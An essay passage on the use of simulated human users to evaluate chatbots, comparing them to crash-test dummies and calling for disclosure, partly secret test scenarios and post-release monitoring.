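Companies often build the simulated humans they use to judge their own systems. They know those systems well, but they can also choose a simulator after seeing which one gives the most favorable results. An independent evaluator should be able to run the simulator, change its settings and add new scenarios.

Crash-test dummies are a useful model for judging simulated humans as safety evidence. NHTSA publishes the THOR-05F's drawings, test procedures and evaluation reports, so manufacturers can study the device the regulator uses. Changes to regulated dummies are also public. In *Anthropomorphic Test Devices, HIII 5th Percentile Female Test Dummy* (2025), NHTSA revised a dummy's chest jacket because jackets in use didn't match the specification, and its spine box because loose fasteners could disturb the readings. A company can update the language model behind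 a simulated user without any comparable procedure.

For chatbots, developers should disclose the exact model that played the user, its full instructions and settings, how many conversations they ran, and which ones they discarded. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) does some of this. It names Claude Sonnet 5 as its simulated user, keeps the instructions and settings the same for every chatbot it tests, and reports that it runs one conversation of at most six turns per scenario and chatbot. It also discloses that it chose Sonnet 5 from six candidates by having five internal experts rate how realistic each one was, so readers can see that the check on realism was small.

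Publishing the full test in advance would make it easier to train a chatbot to pass. An independent body could publish the method and some of the scenarios, and keep the rest secret until after the test.

### Monitoring after release

Monitoring can show whether a simulation deserved the weight it was given. Before release, the developer should record how often it expects each kind of failure based on the simulation, and after release it should compare those estimates with the rates in real use. If failures are five times as common as estimated, later results from the same simulator should count for much less, and the developer may have to withdraw the system.

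Some harm doesn't appear in chat logs. Someone who leaves after a bad reply may look the same as someone who got the help they needed, so developers also need complaints, follow-up surveys and reports from clinicians. Monitoring also comes too late for the first people affected. In an interview by Frances (2026), two specialists in stress testing, Monperrus and Stenqvist, call it unconscionable to wait until users are harmed before identifying dangers. A gradual release reduces this early harm. If a fault harms one user in 1,000, it would harm about ten people in a release to 10,000 and about 1,000 in a release to a million.
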